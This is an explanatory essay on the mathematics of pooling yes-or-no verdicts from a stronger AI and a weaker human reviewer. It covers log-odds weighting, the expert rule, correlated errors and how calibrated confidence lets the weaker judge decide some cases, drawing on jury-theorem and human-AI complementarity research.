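# Why a weaker judge has no influence beside a stronger one, and what can give it some

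## Two judges and one yes-or-no question

A human reviewer and an AI system separately answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence is accurate, a scan shows a tumour, or a payment is fraudulent. The AI is right more often. When their answers differ, someone must decide how the human's answer should affect the final decision.

The problem is older than AI. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, asked how likely a group of voters is to reach the correct decision. Economists, political scientists and statisticians have since worked out how best to pool the opinions of experts of unequal ability. Their work applies to a person beside a machine as well as to a committee, because the results depend only on how often each judge is right. A judge here is anyone or anything that gives a yes-or-no verdict on a case.

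Such pairs now appear in AI oversight, where people check what AI systems produce for errors and harm. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI and a pool of human raters check the same 1,918 sentences for factual accuracy. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the humans 75.1%. The paper distinguishes two ways of using such a pair. In hybridization, the human and the AI judge in isolation, and a rule then combines their verdicts or chooses between them. In rater assistance, the human sees some of the AI's work before judging. The basic problem concerns judges in isolation, because a reviewer who has already read the AI's answer may repeat it, making the human verdict partly a copy.

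### Accuracy, independence, base rates and costs

A judge's accuracy, called "competence" in the older literature, is the probability that its verdict is correct. This assumes that there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the judges think. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, Shapley and Grofman (1984) answered the objection that accuracy can't be measured, partly by pointing out that anyone can score a judge's track record on multiple-choice exams or on predictions of whether gold will go up or down the next day. Researchers score AI raters in the same way, against reference answers, so the quality of those answers matters a good deal. Jain and colleagues used reference labels from high-quality human raters, so their 87.7% is strictly a rate of agreement with more careful humans.

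A judge's accuracy also depends on the collection of cases. Someone who is right 80% of the time overall may be nearly perfect on easy cases and worse than a coin toss on cases where the evidence misleads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) expresses overall accuracy as an average of the accuracies on each kind of case, weighted by how common each kind is. The basic problem ignores this variation. It gives each judge a single accuracy and assumes it is the same whether the true answer is yes or no.

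Two competent judges will agree more often than chance because both are tracking the truth, so their verdicts are usually required to be only conditionally independent, which means that once the true answer is fixed, knowing one judge's verdict gives no further information about the other's. For example, suppose the human is right on 80% of the cases whose true answer is yes. Under conditional independence, the human is right on 80% of the yes cases the AI got right and also on 80% of those the AI got wrong.

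Putting the judges in separate rooms does not guarantee conditional independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes common causes, such as shared evidence or shared habits of thought, that push several judges towards the same mistake. A forged document in the case file can fool both the human and the AI even if they never communicate. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a correlation of 0.41 between human and AI errors, where 0 means unrelated mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), many of the examples that the AI got wrong were hard for the humans too. Conditional independence is therefore an idealisation that overstates how much the weaker judge can help, because when errors coincide, the human is less likely to be right in the cases where the AI needs correcting.

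The base rate is how often the true answer is yes. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, make the standard assumption that yes and no are equally common, which they call "unbiased truth". They consider this a mild simplification, since anyone with data can estimate the real proportion, and they call independence the only truly restrictive assumption. Fraud and disease, for example, are far rarer than one case in two.

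Finally, a judge can wrongly say yes, which in a criminal court means convicting an innocent person, or wrongly say no, which means acquitting a guilty one. If the two errors are equally bad, the best rule for combining verdicts is the one that is right most often. If one error is worse, a rule that makes more mistakes overall can still be better because it makes fewer of the worse kind.

### Odds, log-odds and Bayes' rule

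The evidence from two verdicts is easier to combine using odds than percentages. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability p becomes p/(1−p). A probability of 50% is odds of 1:1, 80% is 4:1 and 95% is 19:1. Dividing the first number by the sum of both converts odds back to a probability, so 4:1 gives 4/5, or 80%.

Bayes' rule is the theorem that tells how far to shift a belief on meeting new evidence. In terms of odds it is a single multiplication:

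odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no. *Introduction to Bayes' rule odds form* illustrates it with an illness that affects 20 of every 100 students, so the odds of being sick start at 1:4. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick students and 30% of the healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3:1. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives 3:4, or a 43% chance that a student with a positive result is sick. Counting students gives the same answer, since 18 of the 20 sick students and 24 of the 80 healthy ones test positive, and 18 out of 42 is 43%.

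Suppose a second test, just as good, also comes back positive. If the two tests' errors are conditionally independent, the odds triple again, to 9:4, and the chance of illness rises to 69%. If the second test just repeats the first one's errors, tripling the odds again counts the same evidence twice.

The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1−p)). They are 0 when yes and no are equally likely, positive when yes is more likely, and negative when no is more likely. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each positive test in the medical example adds 1.10 to the log-odds, which start at −1.39 and reach +0.81 after two tests.

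On this scale, a piece of evidence moves a belief by the same distance wherever the belief started. On a percentage scale, the distance varies. *Bayes' rule*, on the mathematical explanation website Arbital, gives the example of a belief that starts at 50% and is updated on five independent pieces of evidence, each of which doubles the odds. The probability rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and then 97%, in smaller and smaller steps, although each piece of evidence is equally strong.

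The same distortion affects comparisons between judges. If a judge is right 80% of the time whether the true answer is yes or no, a yes from that judge is four times as probable when the true answer is yes (80%) as when it is no (20%), so its likelihood ratio is 4:1. For a judge who is right 95% of the time, the ratio is 19:1. In log-odds, the two accuracies are 1.39 and 2.94, so the better judge's verdict carries more than twice the weight of evidence, even though 80% and 95% look fairly close.

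With a base rate of one half, the odds that a verdict is correct are the judge's odds of being right. This no longer holds when one answer is rare. Arbital gives the example of an HIV screening test that is positive for 99.7% of infected people and negative for 99.8% of uninfected people, in a population where about 1 person in 100,000 has the virus. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is about 500:1, but the starting odds are so low that a person who tests positive has only about a 1 in 200 chance of being infected.

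### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem is the best-known result about pooling verdicts. If the judges are equally accurate, each is right more than half the time, and they err independently, then a majority vote is right more often than any one judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of judges grows. If each judge is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse.

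The original theorem assumes that all judges are equally accurate. Shapley and Grofman call this assumption "highly unrealistic", and without it the conclusion no longer always holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that adding much less competent members can lower a majority's accuracy, even if each new member is right more than half the time. With only two judges, majority voting has a more basic problem, because it gives no answer when they disagree.

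According to Shapley and Grofman, the best general way to pool the verdicts of unequal judges is a vote weighted by each judge's log-odds of being correct. With two judges, this means always following the better one.

### An AI at 95% and a human at 80%

Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and a human 80% of the time, on yes-cases and no-cases alike. Suppose also that their verdicts are conditionally independent given the true answer, the base rate is one half, and the two kinds of error are equally bad. These figures are invented, and the calculations based on them don't come from a published study.

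If the AI is right 95% of the time, the human is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are right in 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of cases. The AI alone is right in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%, the human alone in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%, and both are wrong in the remaining 1%. The table also gives real figures from Shi and colleagues, who compared committees of three human raters with an AI model on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety. The both-right and both-wrong figures for that study are calculated by subtraction.

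| Outcome, per 100 cases | Running example | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76 | 49.8 |
| Only the AI right | 19 | 15.5 |
| Only the human right | 4 | 12.7 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 22.0 |

The measured pair is much more evenly matched than the invented one, with the AI right 65.3% of the time and the humans 62.5%. Their errors are also far from independent. Both were wrong on 22 questions in 100, compared with about 13 if they had erred independently.

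Shi and colleagues call the two middle rows the "opportunity" and the "risk". In the opportunity cases only the human is right, so taking the human's answer would correct a mistake. In the risk cases only the AI is right, so taking the human's answer would introduce one. An oracle that always picked the right judge would take the human's answer in every opportunity case and in no risk case, and in the running example it would be right 99 times in 100. Nobody has such an oracle, and someone who sees only the two verdicts knows that the judges disagree in 23 cases out of 100 but can't tell the 4 where the human is right from the 19 where the AI is.

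### What "having a role" can mean

People who want a human involved in such decisions may mean that the human's verdict should be able to change the decision, that it should add information, or that the human should have the final say. An arrangement can provide any one of these without the others.

A vote is decisive if, in at least one possible situation, switching it switches the outcome. On a nine-person jury that decides by majority, every vote is decisive because the other eight may split four against four. In game theory, a voter whose vote is not decisive is called a dummy, and a dummy can have a large nominal weight. Shapley and Grofman stress that the weight a judge deserves depends only on that judge's own accuracy, while the power that weight gives depends on who else is voting, so the same judge can be a dictator in one group and a dummy in another.

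The human's answer still carries information. In the running example, suppose the AI says yes. If the human also says yes, the odds that the answer is yes are 19 × 4, or 76:1, a probability of 98.7%. If the human says no, the odds are 19 ÷ 4, or 4.75:1, a probability of 82.6%. These figures match the table, where the AI is right in 76 of 77 agreements and 19 of 23 disagreements. The human's dissent therefore raises the chance that the AI is wrong from 5% to about 17%. Yes is still the better answer, but the change could matter a great deal to someone with a further option, such as ordering another test before acting.

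The final say is a matter of authority. Suppose an institution lets the human decide after both verdicts are in. A reviewer who always adopts the AI's answer is right 95 times in 100, and one who always keeps their own verdict is right 80 times in 100, though both have the same authority. For anyone in between, the result depends on which of the 23 disagreements they settle by overruling the AI. By contrast, someone whose dissent only triggers a retest can offer information but has no authority over the outcome.

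## Why the weaker of two votes never changes the best decision

Suppose the only information available is two yes-or-no verdicts and the accuracy of the judge who gave each one. The rule that is right most often is to always adopt the more accurate judge's verdict, a policy known in the literature on voting as the expert rule. This holds however small the gap in accuracy, though it is easier to accept for judges at 99% and 51% than for judges at 95% and 94%, where ignoring the second opinion seems wasteful.

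The running example is again the invented pair, an AI at 95% and a human at 80%.

### Adding up the evidence

With a base rate of one half, the odds of yes before any vote are 1:1, so the log-odds are 0. A yes vote from a judge of accuracy p, equally reliable on yes-cases and no-cases, has a likelihood ratio of p/(1−p). It therefore adds w = ln(p/(1−p)), the judge's log-odds weight, to the log-odds, and a no vote subtracts w.

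If the judges' errors are conditionally independent, the probability of a whole set of verdicts, given the true answer, is the product of the separate probabilities. The likelihood ratios then multiply, and their logarithms add. Write x = +1 for a yes and x = −1 for a no. After n verdicts,

log-odds of yes = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

When the two kinds of error are equally bad, the best decision is the more probable answer, which is yes if the sum is positive and no if it is negative. If the sum is zero, either answer will do. This rule is a weighted vote, although the derivation did not assume that the judges should vote. It is the best of all procedures for turning a set of verdicts into an answer, because it picks the more probable answer for every possible set.

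### The larger weight always wins

With two judges, if the AI is more accurate than the human and both have accuracy above one half, both weights are positive and the AI's is larger. The sum of the two terms therefore always has the sign of the AI's term, whichever way the human votes. In the running example, the AI's weight is ln 19 = 2.944 and the human's is ln 4 = 1.386.

| AI | Human | Log-odds of yes | Best decision | Odds that the AI is right | Chance that the AI is right |
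|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +4.331 | Yes | 76:1 | 98.7% |
| Yes | No | +1.558 | Yes | 4.75:1 | 82.6% |
| No | Yes | −1.558 | No | 4.75:1 | 82.6% |
| No | No | −4.331 | No | 76:1 | 98.7% |

The "best decision" column copies the AI's column.

Berend and Kontorovich prove the general rule by a different route, which needs no logarithms for two judges. In 100 cases, there are 9.5 where the AI correctly says yes and the human says no, and 2 where the AI says yes and the human correctly says no. Someone who sees only the verdicts can't tell these two groups apart, so any rule must give both the same answer, and the best rule gives the answer that is right for the larger group. The other three patterns of verdicts work in the same way, and the larger groups from all four add up to 38 + 38 + 9.5 + 9.5 = 95, which is the AI's own score.

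When the expert is more accurate than the human, every departure from the expert rule lowers accuracy. A rule that sides with the human in a fraction s of the disagreements, chosen without further information, is right 95 − 15s times in 100. Tossing a coin whenever the judges disagree gives 87.5, halfway between the two judges. If the judges are equally accurate, departing from the rule does not change accuracy. A pair of 80% judges who settle disagreements by any method that ignores the case is right 80% of the time.

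A judge who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so the rule reverses that judge's verdicts. Strictly, "weaker" therefore means "closer to 50%". Someone who is right only 2% of the time has a weight of −3.89, and the opposite of what they say would be right more often than the AI.

The argument carries over to questions with more than two possible answers, at least under simple assumptions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies how best to combine the answers of several large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. With K options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, a model that is right with probability p gets a weight of ln((K−1)p/(1−p)). The paper proves that following a single model is optimal only if its weight is at least the sum of the other weights. With only two models, the stronger one always meets this condition.

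### Who found the rule

Several people worked out the log-odds weights separately. Shapley and Grofman trace them to W. H. Pierce's 1961 doctoral thesis at Stanford, which was about building reliable digital systems from unreliable parts by having several parts do the same job. IRE (1962), a convention record of the Institute of Radio Engineers, lists a paper by Pierce on "adaptive decision elements" for such systems. The same mathematics appears in Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* and in Richard Duda and Peter Hart's 1973 textbook on pattern recognition.

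Economists reached the rule by thinking about committees, which none of these authors had in mind. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, considered people who share a goal but differ in their ability to identify the right course of action, such as a firm's heads of production, marketing and personnel. Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, had proved the theorem in 1979 without knowing of the earlier work. He and the political scientist Bernard Grofman had learned of the other proofs by the time they published the theorem in 1984, and they left out their own proof because it was so similar.

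Berend and Kontorovich connect the rule to naive Bayes, a standard classification method that treats each piece of evidence as independent. They also connect it to the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, by which the best test between two hypotheses compares their likelihood ratio with a threshold. These results give the rule a firm basis, so any argument about whether to follow it has to be about its assumptions.

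### Weight and power

The human in the running example holds 1.386 of a total weight of 4.331, almost a third. That share of the votes would usually give a shareholder some influence, but here the AI holds a majority by itself. In game theory terms, the AI is a dictator and the human is a dummy. The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices, which measure voting power by how often a vote is decisive, both give the AI a power of 1 and the human a power of 0.

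A judge's power can change when the others in the group change, even if the judge's own weight stays the same. Shapley and Grofman give the example of three judges with accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%. The judges' weights, in natural logarithms, are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. Since 0.85 is more than the other two combined, the 70% judge should decide alone. A simple majority vote would be right only 67.3% of the time.

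If the 55% judge improves to 65%, that judge's weight rises to 0.62. The two weaker judges together now outweigh the strongest one, so the best rule becomes a simple majority, which is right 71.9% of the time. The 60% judge was a dummy and now has as much influence as the other two, without becoming any more accurate. (Both majority figures are calculated from the judges' accuracies.) With only two judges, the weaker one is always a dummy because there is no third judge to combine with.

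Shapley and Grofman point out that many different sets of weights produce the same decisions. For two judges, weights of 51 and 49 have the same effect as 100 and 0. An institution could give its human reviewer 49% of the vote and its AI 51%, call this a near-equal partnership, and get the AI's decision every time.

### Correlated errors don't rescue the weaker vote

The derivation assumed that the judges' errors are conditionally independent, which they rarely are in practice. But with only two judges, a weaker human has no influence even if their mistakes are very different from the AI's, and the proof is short.

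Let a be the probability that both judges are right, b that only the AI is right, c that only the human is right, and d that both are wrong. The AI's accuracy p is a + b and the human's accuracy q is a + c. Subtracting one from the other gives

b − c = p − q

and, because the four probabilities add up to 1,

a − d = p + q − 1

Both equations hold for any correlation, so the data from Shi and colleagues necessarily fit them. The AI-only and human-only cases differ by 2.8 in 100, as do the two accuracies.

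The table shows how far the overlap can vary in the running example.

| Per 100 cases | Both right | Only the AI right | Only the human right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors overlap as much as possible | 80 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Errors independent | 76 | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| Errors never overlap | 75 | 20 | 5 | 0 |

In the bottom row the human catches all of the AI's mistakes, so the two judges are as complementary as they can be. The human still makes 20 wrong objections for every 5 correct ones.

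To turn the two equations into a statement about the best decision, three conditions are needed:

1. The base rate is one half.
2. The two kinds of error are equally bad.
3. The probabilities a, b, c and d are the same whether the true answer is yes or no.

Suppose the AI says yes and the human says no. If the true answer is yes, only the AI is right, which has probability b. If it is no, only the human is right, which has probability c. Yes and no were equally likely beforehand, so the odds in favour of the AI are b:c, and b is larger than c whenever the AI is more accurate. The same reasoning applies if the AI says no and the human says yes. If the judges agree, the odds that they are right are a:d, which favours their answer as long as their accuracies add up to more than 100%. So the expert rule is optimal, and applying it doesn't require knowing the correlation.

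Agreement between two judges is safer evidence than agreement in a larger group. Shapley and Grofman describe three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If all three agree, they must all be wrong, and the best rule is to do the opposite of what they say. Two judges who meet the conditions above can produce this result only if their accuracies add up to less than 100%.

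The third condition matters when the judges are close in accuracy. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and the human 65%, on yes-cases and no-cases alike. Suppose also that on yes-cases the human is right only when the AI is too, while on no-cases the two are never wrong together. The AI then says yes while the human says no in 5% of yes-cases and 30% of no-cases, so the human should prevail in that kind of disagreement. Saying yes only when both judges do is right on 65% of yes-cases and all no-cases, an average of 82.5%, compared with 70% for the AI alone.

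A pattern like this can help only if the human is nearly as good as the AI. When each judge is equally accurate on both kinds of case, the human's vote is redundant under every possible correlation as long as q is between 2 − 2p and 2p − 1. For an AI at 95%, that range is 10% to 90%. The human at 80% is well inside it, so the third condition could be dropped.

### When nobody knows how the errors overlap

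An organisation may know how accurate each judge is without having compared their mistakes case by case. For this situation, De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, prove that when there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, using the best source alone gives the best guaranteed result, meaning the best result under the least favourable correlation. Their theorem covers any base rate and any costs, so it is much broader than the argument above. It is also weaker, because it concerns the worst case and the actual correlation may be more favourable.

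In the paper's example, patients are equally likely to have Covid or flu. A treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and does harm worth 20 to a flu patient. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, and a fever in 50% and 10%. Treating everyone with a cough yields 8.5 per patient on average, and treating everyone with a fever yields 6.5. The paper does not calculate the result of treating anyone with either symptom, but the same numbers give 8.75 if the symptoms are conditionally independent and only 7.5 if they overlap in the least helpful way. The cough rule is therefore the cautious choice, though someone who knew that the symptoms were conditionally independent should treat patients with either symptom.

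Having each judge report a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict does not get around the problem, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that the probabilities are calibrated, so that among the cases to which a judge gives 70%, 70% really are yeses. They call a fixed rule for combining the reports reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate judge, whatever the circumstances. Every rule that meets even this low standard follows the same judge essentially always, except where another judge is completely certain.

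Averaging the judges' probabilities and siding with the more confident judge both fail the test, because a judge who is calibrated overall may not be calibrated on the cases where the other judge disagrees. Peng and colleagues say that guaranteeing a gain also requires either independence or data on how the judges' predictions relate to each other and to the true answers. Their theorem is not a reason to avoid combining judges when such data exist.

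### What the weaker verdict is worth

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) makes "redundant" precise. It defines a signal's value as how much the signal lowers the smallest achievable expected loss, compared with deciding without any signal. A signal's marginal value is how much it lowers that loss for someone who already has another signal and uses both as well as possible. The paper uses this definition to study what an AI adds to a human, but it also applies to what a human adds to an AI.

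If each wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, the average loss per case is 0.50 with no verdict, 0.20 with the human's verdict alone, 0.05 with the AI's verdict alone, and still 0.05 with both. The human's verdict is therefore worth 0.30 by itself, but its marginal value beside the AI's is zero. The AI's marginal value beside the human's is 0.15.

These figures depend on what the decision is. Suppose someone has to state a probability instead of choosing yes or no, and is scored by log loss, a penalty that grows steeply for confident mistakes. The best possible average penalty is 0.199 with only the AI's verdict and 0.160 with both verdicts, about a fifth lower. The penalty falls because the forecaster can say 98.7% when the human agrees with the AI and 82.6% when the human disagrees, instead of 95% every time.

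A better-informed probability is also useful when there is an option besides yes and no. Suppose a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, and a full investigation, which always finds the true answer, counts as a loss of 0.1. With only the AI's verdict, each case has a 5% chance of error, so accepting the verdict has an expected loss of 0.05, which is less than the loss from investigating. Over 100 cases, that adds up to 5. With both verdicts, the sensible policy is to investigate the 23 disagreements and accept the rest. The investigations add up to 2.3, and the one case where both judges are wrong adds 1, for a total of 3.3.

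The AI's chance of error is 1.3% when the judges agree and 17.4% when they disagree. The human's verdict is therefore useful here when an investigation costs between 1.3% and 17.4% as much as a wrong decision, because it is then best to investigate only the disagreements. Below that range it is best to investigate every case, and above it none. Postponing a case works the same way, with the cost of delay in place of the cost of investigation. The human's dissent also helps locate mistakes. An audit of the 23 disagreements would find four errors, while an audit of 23 of the AI's decisions picked at random would find about one on average.

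De Oliveira and colleagues find a similar effect in their medical example. When they add a second treatment, for flu, there are four possible actions and the fever becomes useful again. Basing both treatments on a single symptom guarantees 15, whereas using the cough to decide on the Covid treatment and the fever to decide on the flu treatment guarantees 17.

### Doesn't extra evidence always help?

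A second opinion from someone who is right 80% of the time is real evidence, yet it can be worthless for a particular decision, which many people find hard to accept. A theorem shows that extra information never makes things worse for someone who uses it optimally, since they can always ignore it, but not that it always makes things better. (Real people can do worse with it, for instance by counting shared evidence twice.) The statistician David Blackwell defined one source as more informative than another if it is at least as useful in every decision problem. By this definition, the pair of verdicts is more informative than the AI's verdict alone, and the second verdict can improve some decisions, such as whether to investigate. It does not improve a plain choice between yes and no under the conditions above.

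Evidence is useful only if it can move a belief across the point where the best action changes. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, which may be far too low to justify treatment. If the doctor and the AI err independently, two flags raise it to 83.1%. Either flag alone might be almost worthless because it would never lead to treatment, but the second flag is very valuable once the first is there. Amin and colleagues prove that the value a signal adds to another, divided by its value alone, can be any number from zero upwards.

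In the running example, the best action changes when the probability of yes crosses 50%. After the AI has said yes, the human's no can bring the probability below 50% only if the human is more than 19 times as likely to say no when the true answer is no as when it is yes. A human who is right 80% of the time on every kind of case is only 4 times as likely to do so, so their no never changes the action.

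## How confidence on each case gives the weaker judge a decisive vote

A yes or no vote doesn't show how sure the judge is about the case. An AI that is right 95% of the time may be almost certain about most cases and close to guessing on a few, and the confidence of a human who is right 80% of the time varies too. The expert rule works because every vote from the same judge carries the same weight, 2.944 for the AI and 1.386 for the human. If the weights can change from case to case, the human's will sometimes be larger, and then the human's opinion decides.

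### Adding log-odds case by case

Suppose that each judge states a probability of yes instead of voting, and that both judges are calibrated. Their statements are independent given the true answer, and the base rate is one half. When the AI says 60%, the odds of yes are 1.5:1, so the AI is 1.5 times as likely to say 60% when the answer is yes as when it is no. A judge's stated odds are therefore the likelihood ratio of the statement. By Bayes' rule, we can combine the two judges' statements by multiplying their odds, or equivalently by adding their log-odds.

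Suppose the AI gives yes a probability of 60% and the human gives no a probability of 80%. The odds of yes are then 1.5:1 according to the AI and 1:4 according to the human. Multiplying them gives 0.375:1, so the probability of yes is 27% and the best answer is no, at 73%. In log-odds, the AI contributes +0.405 and the human −1.386, so the human's greater confidence decides this case even though the AI has the better record.

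When the judges lean in opposite directions, the sum takes the sign of the term with the larger magnitude, so under these conditions the best policy is to follow whichever judge is more confident about the case. Their overall accuracies don't appear in the calculation because the stated probabilities already reflect them. A calibrated judge's accuracy equals that judge's average confidence, so one who is right 80% of the time can't report 95% confidence on every case.

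If the base rate is not one half, both judges have already allowed for it, so adding their log-odds counts it twice. Subtracting the log-odds of the base rate once corrects this and can reverse the answer. For example, if only 10% of cases are yes, a human who puts yes at 20% has found evidence for yes, and combining that with the AI's 60% gives 77%.

### When only the AI reports its confidence

Many AI classifiers attach a probability to each answer, while people usually just give the answer. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) presents a method for combining the two. People give only a label, because stating calibrated confidence is difficult and takes time. The method then updates the AI's calibrated probability using the human's label, weighted by the human's past record. In the running example,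 a human yes multiplies the odds by 4 and a human no divides them by 4 in every case.

The AI's 95% can hide very different patterns. Suppose that it is right 98% of the time on nine tenths of the cases and 68% of the time on the remaining tenth, and that its stated confidence shows which group a case belongs to. The human is right 80% of the time in both groups. (This split is invented, like the rest of the example.)

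| Per 1,000 cases | Number | AI right | Human right | AI's log-odds weight | Human's log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI confident | 900 | 882 | 720 | 3.89 | 1.39 |
| AI unsure | 100 | 68 | 80 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 950 | 800 | | |

The best policy is to take the AI's answer when it is confident and the human's when it is not. This gets 882 + 80 = 962 of the 1,000 cases right, or 96.2%. If the errors are independent, the judges disagree on about 39 of the 100 cases where the AI is unsure. The human is right in about 26 of these and the AI in about 14, so following the human adds 12 correct answers.

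The benefit of handing over the cases where the AI is unsure depends on the human's accuracy on those cases, and the human's average accuracy is a poor guide to it. Suppose the unsure cases are hard for people too, so the human is right on 60% of them and on about 82% of the others. The human's average is still 80%, but handing over the unsure cases now lowers accuracy to 94.2%. A human who tosses a coin on the 900 confident cases and is right on 80% of the unsure ones has an average of only 53% but still lifts the pair to 96.2%. Neither result depends on how the two judges' errors overlap, because the policy's accuracy on the unsure cases is the human's accuracy there.

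The gain also depends on how well the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time in every group of cases anyone can identify, a human who is right 80% of the time can't improve its yes-or-no decisions. If the AI is always right on nine tenths of the cases and right half the time on the rest, its accuracy is still 95%, but the pair reaches 98% when the human decides those remaining cases.

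The AI's confidence helps only if it matches how often the AI is right. For yes-or-no questions, Kerrigan and colleagues prove that the combined answer of the AI and the human is right whenever the odds the AI gives to the true answer, multiplied by the odds implied by the human's label, come to more than 1. If the AI claims 90% confidence on the unsure cases, where it is actually right 68% of the time, its odds of 9:1 beat the human's 4:1, so the human never changes the answer and accuracy drops back to 95%. If the AI instead claims only 75% on the cases where it is right 98% of the time, the human's 4:1 beats its 3:1, so the human decides every case and accuracy falls to 80%. Kerrigan and colleagues found the same pattern when they rescaled an image classifier's probabilities without changing its answers. As the classifier became more overconfident, the combination's error rate moved towards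 the classifier's own, and as it became underconfident, towards the human's.

### Two noisy readings of the same fact

Real confidence comes in degrees. Signal detection theory, a standard model of perception, represents this by giving each judge a numerical reading that averages +1 when the answer is yes and −1 when it is no, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. When voting, a judge says yes if the reading is positive. The judge's sensitivity is s = 1/σ, and accuracy is Φ(s), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below s. An accuracy of 95% corresponds to a sensitivity of 1.645, and 80% to 0.842.

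Dividing the probability of a reading x under yes by its probability under no gives a likelihood ratio of exp(2x/σ²), so the reading's log-odds are 2x/σ². If the two judges' noise is independent, these add. The best decision is therefore yes when

x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂² > 0

which means weighting each reading by how precise it is. When the answer is yes, this sum has a mean of s₁² + s₂² and a standard deviation of √(s₁² + s₂²). Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the pair's sensitivity:

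s = √(s₁² + s₂²)

For the AI and the human, the combined sensitivity is √(1.645² + 0.842²) = 1.848, which gives an accuracy of about 96.8%. Any judge who is better than chance raises the combined sensitivity above the better judge's own, although a 55% judge adds only about 0.05 percentage points to the AI's 95%.

The same model shows whose confidence is worth more. These are the best achievable accuracies for the pair, calculated from the formulas above:

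| What the judges report | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both give bare verdicts | 95.0% |
| Only the human states a probability | 95.5% |
| Only the AI states a probability | 96.2% |
| Both state probabilities | 96.8% |

Most of the gain comes from the stronger judge, the AI, reporting when its confidence is low. If the AI gives only a verdict, the human has to be more than 95% sure to overrule it, which is rare for someone whose average confidence is 80%. But if the AI accurately reports 60% confidence on a case, a human who is 80% sure can overrule it.

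Even when both judges' probabilities are used, the human only occasionally decides the outcome. The two judges lean in different directions in 23 cases out of 100. The best combination of their probabilities sides with the human in about 3.5 of those 23, and is right in about 2.6 of those 3.5.

### What pairs of people do with confidence

People don't normally tell each other likelihood ratios. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied what people do instead. Two people watched the same pair of brief displays, each showing six striped patches, and said which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. They answered privately, and if they disagreed, they talked until they agreed on an answer. The researchers estimated each person's sensitivity, and the pair's, from how steeply their answers changed with the size of the contrast difference.

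They compared the results with four models. In one, the pair settles disagreements by tossing a coin. In another, the pair learns from feedback who is better and follows that person, which is the expert rule. A third model has the two people pass on their readings and the reliability of those readings separately, which gives the square-root formula. The remaining model, weighted confidence sharing, assumes that each person communicates only the ratio x/σ, the reading divided by its typical error, and that the pair then adds the two ratios. It predicts

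s = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

The √2 is there because the sum of two ratios, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of √2. This formula gives the same result as the square-root formula when the two people's sensitivities are equal and a lower one when they differ, sometimes below the better person's own sensitivity. The pair outperforms its stronger member only if the weaker member's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger member's.

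In the first experiment, the 15 pairs did better than their better member when the two members had similar sensitivities. In the second, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one person's display on some trials. The benefit disappeared on those trials, and most pairs with a sensitivity ratio below 0.4 did worse than the better member alone. The square-root formula overestimated how well the unequal pairs would do, while weighted confidence sharing matched the data. In a third experiment, people could share only their choices, and the 14 pairs did no better than their better member, which is the mathematical limit for two votes without confidence.

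Translated into the terms of the running example, with an AI at 95% and every case equally hard, the two formulas give:

| Human's accuracy | Best combination | Confidence sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95.2% | 91.0% |
| 70% | 95.8% | 93.7% |
| 80% | 96.8% | 96.1% |
| 90% | 98.1% | 98.1% |

Adding ratios matches the AI alone when human accuracy is about 75%. At 80%, it beats the AI alone, but by less than the best method does.

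Adding ratios is worse than optimal because each ratio combines what a person saw and how well that person sees in one number. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, explain this with two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed the line. In an invented example, the first umpire sees the foot 6 cm over the line, with a typical error of 4 cm, and the second sees it 1 cm behind, with a typical error of 1 cm. The ratios are +1.5 and −1, so a pair that adds them decides the foot was over. Weighting each reading by its precision puts the foot about 0.6 cm behind the line.

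If both umpires are perfectly calibrated, and feet land at all distances on either side of the line about equally often, the first umpire should be 93% sure that the foot was over the line and the second 84% sure that it was behind. Adding their log-odds gives a 72% chance that it was over, but the correct figure is a 73% chance that it was behind.

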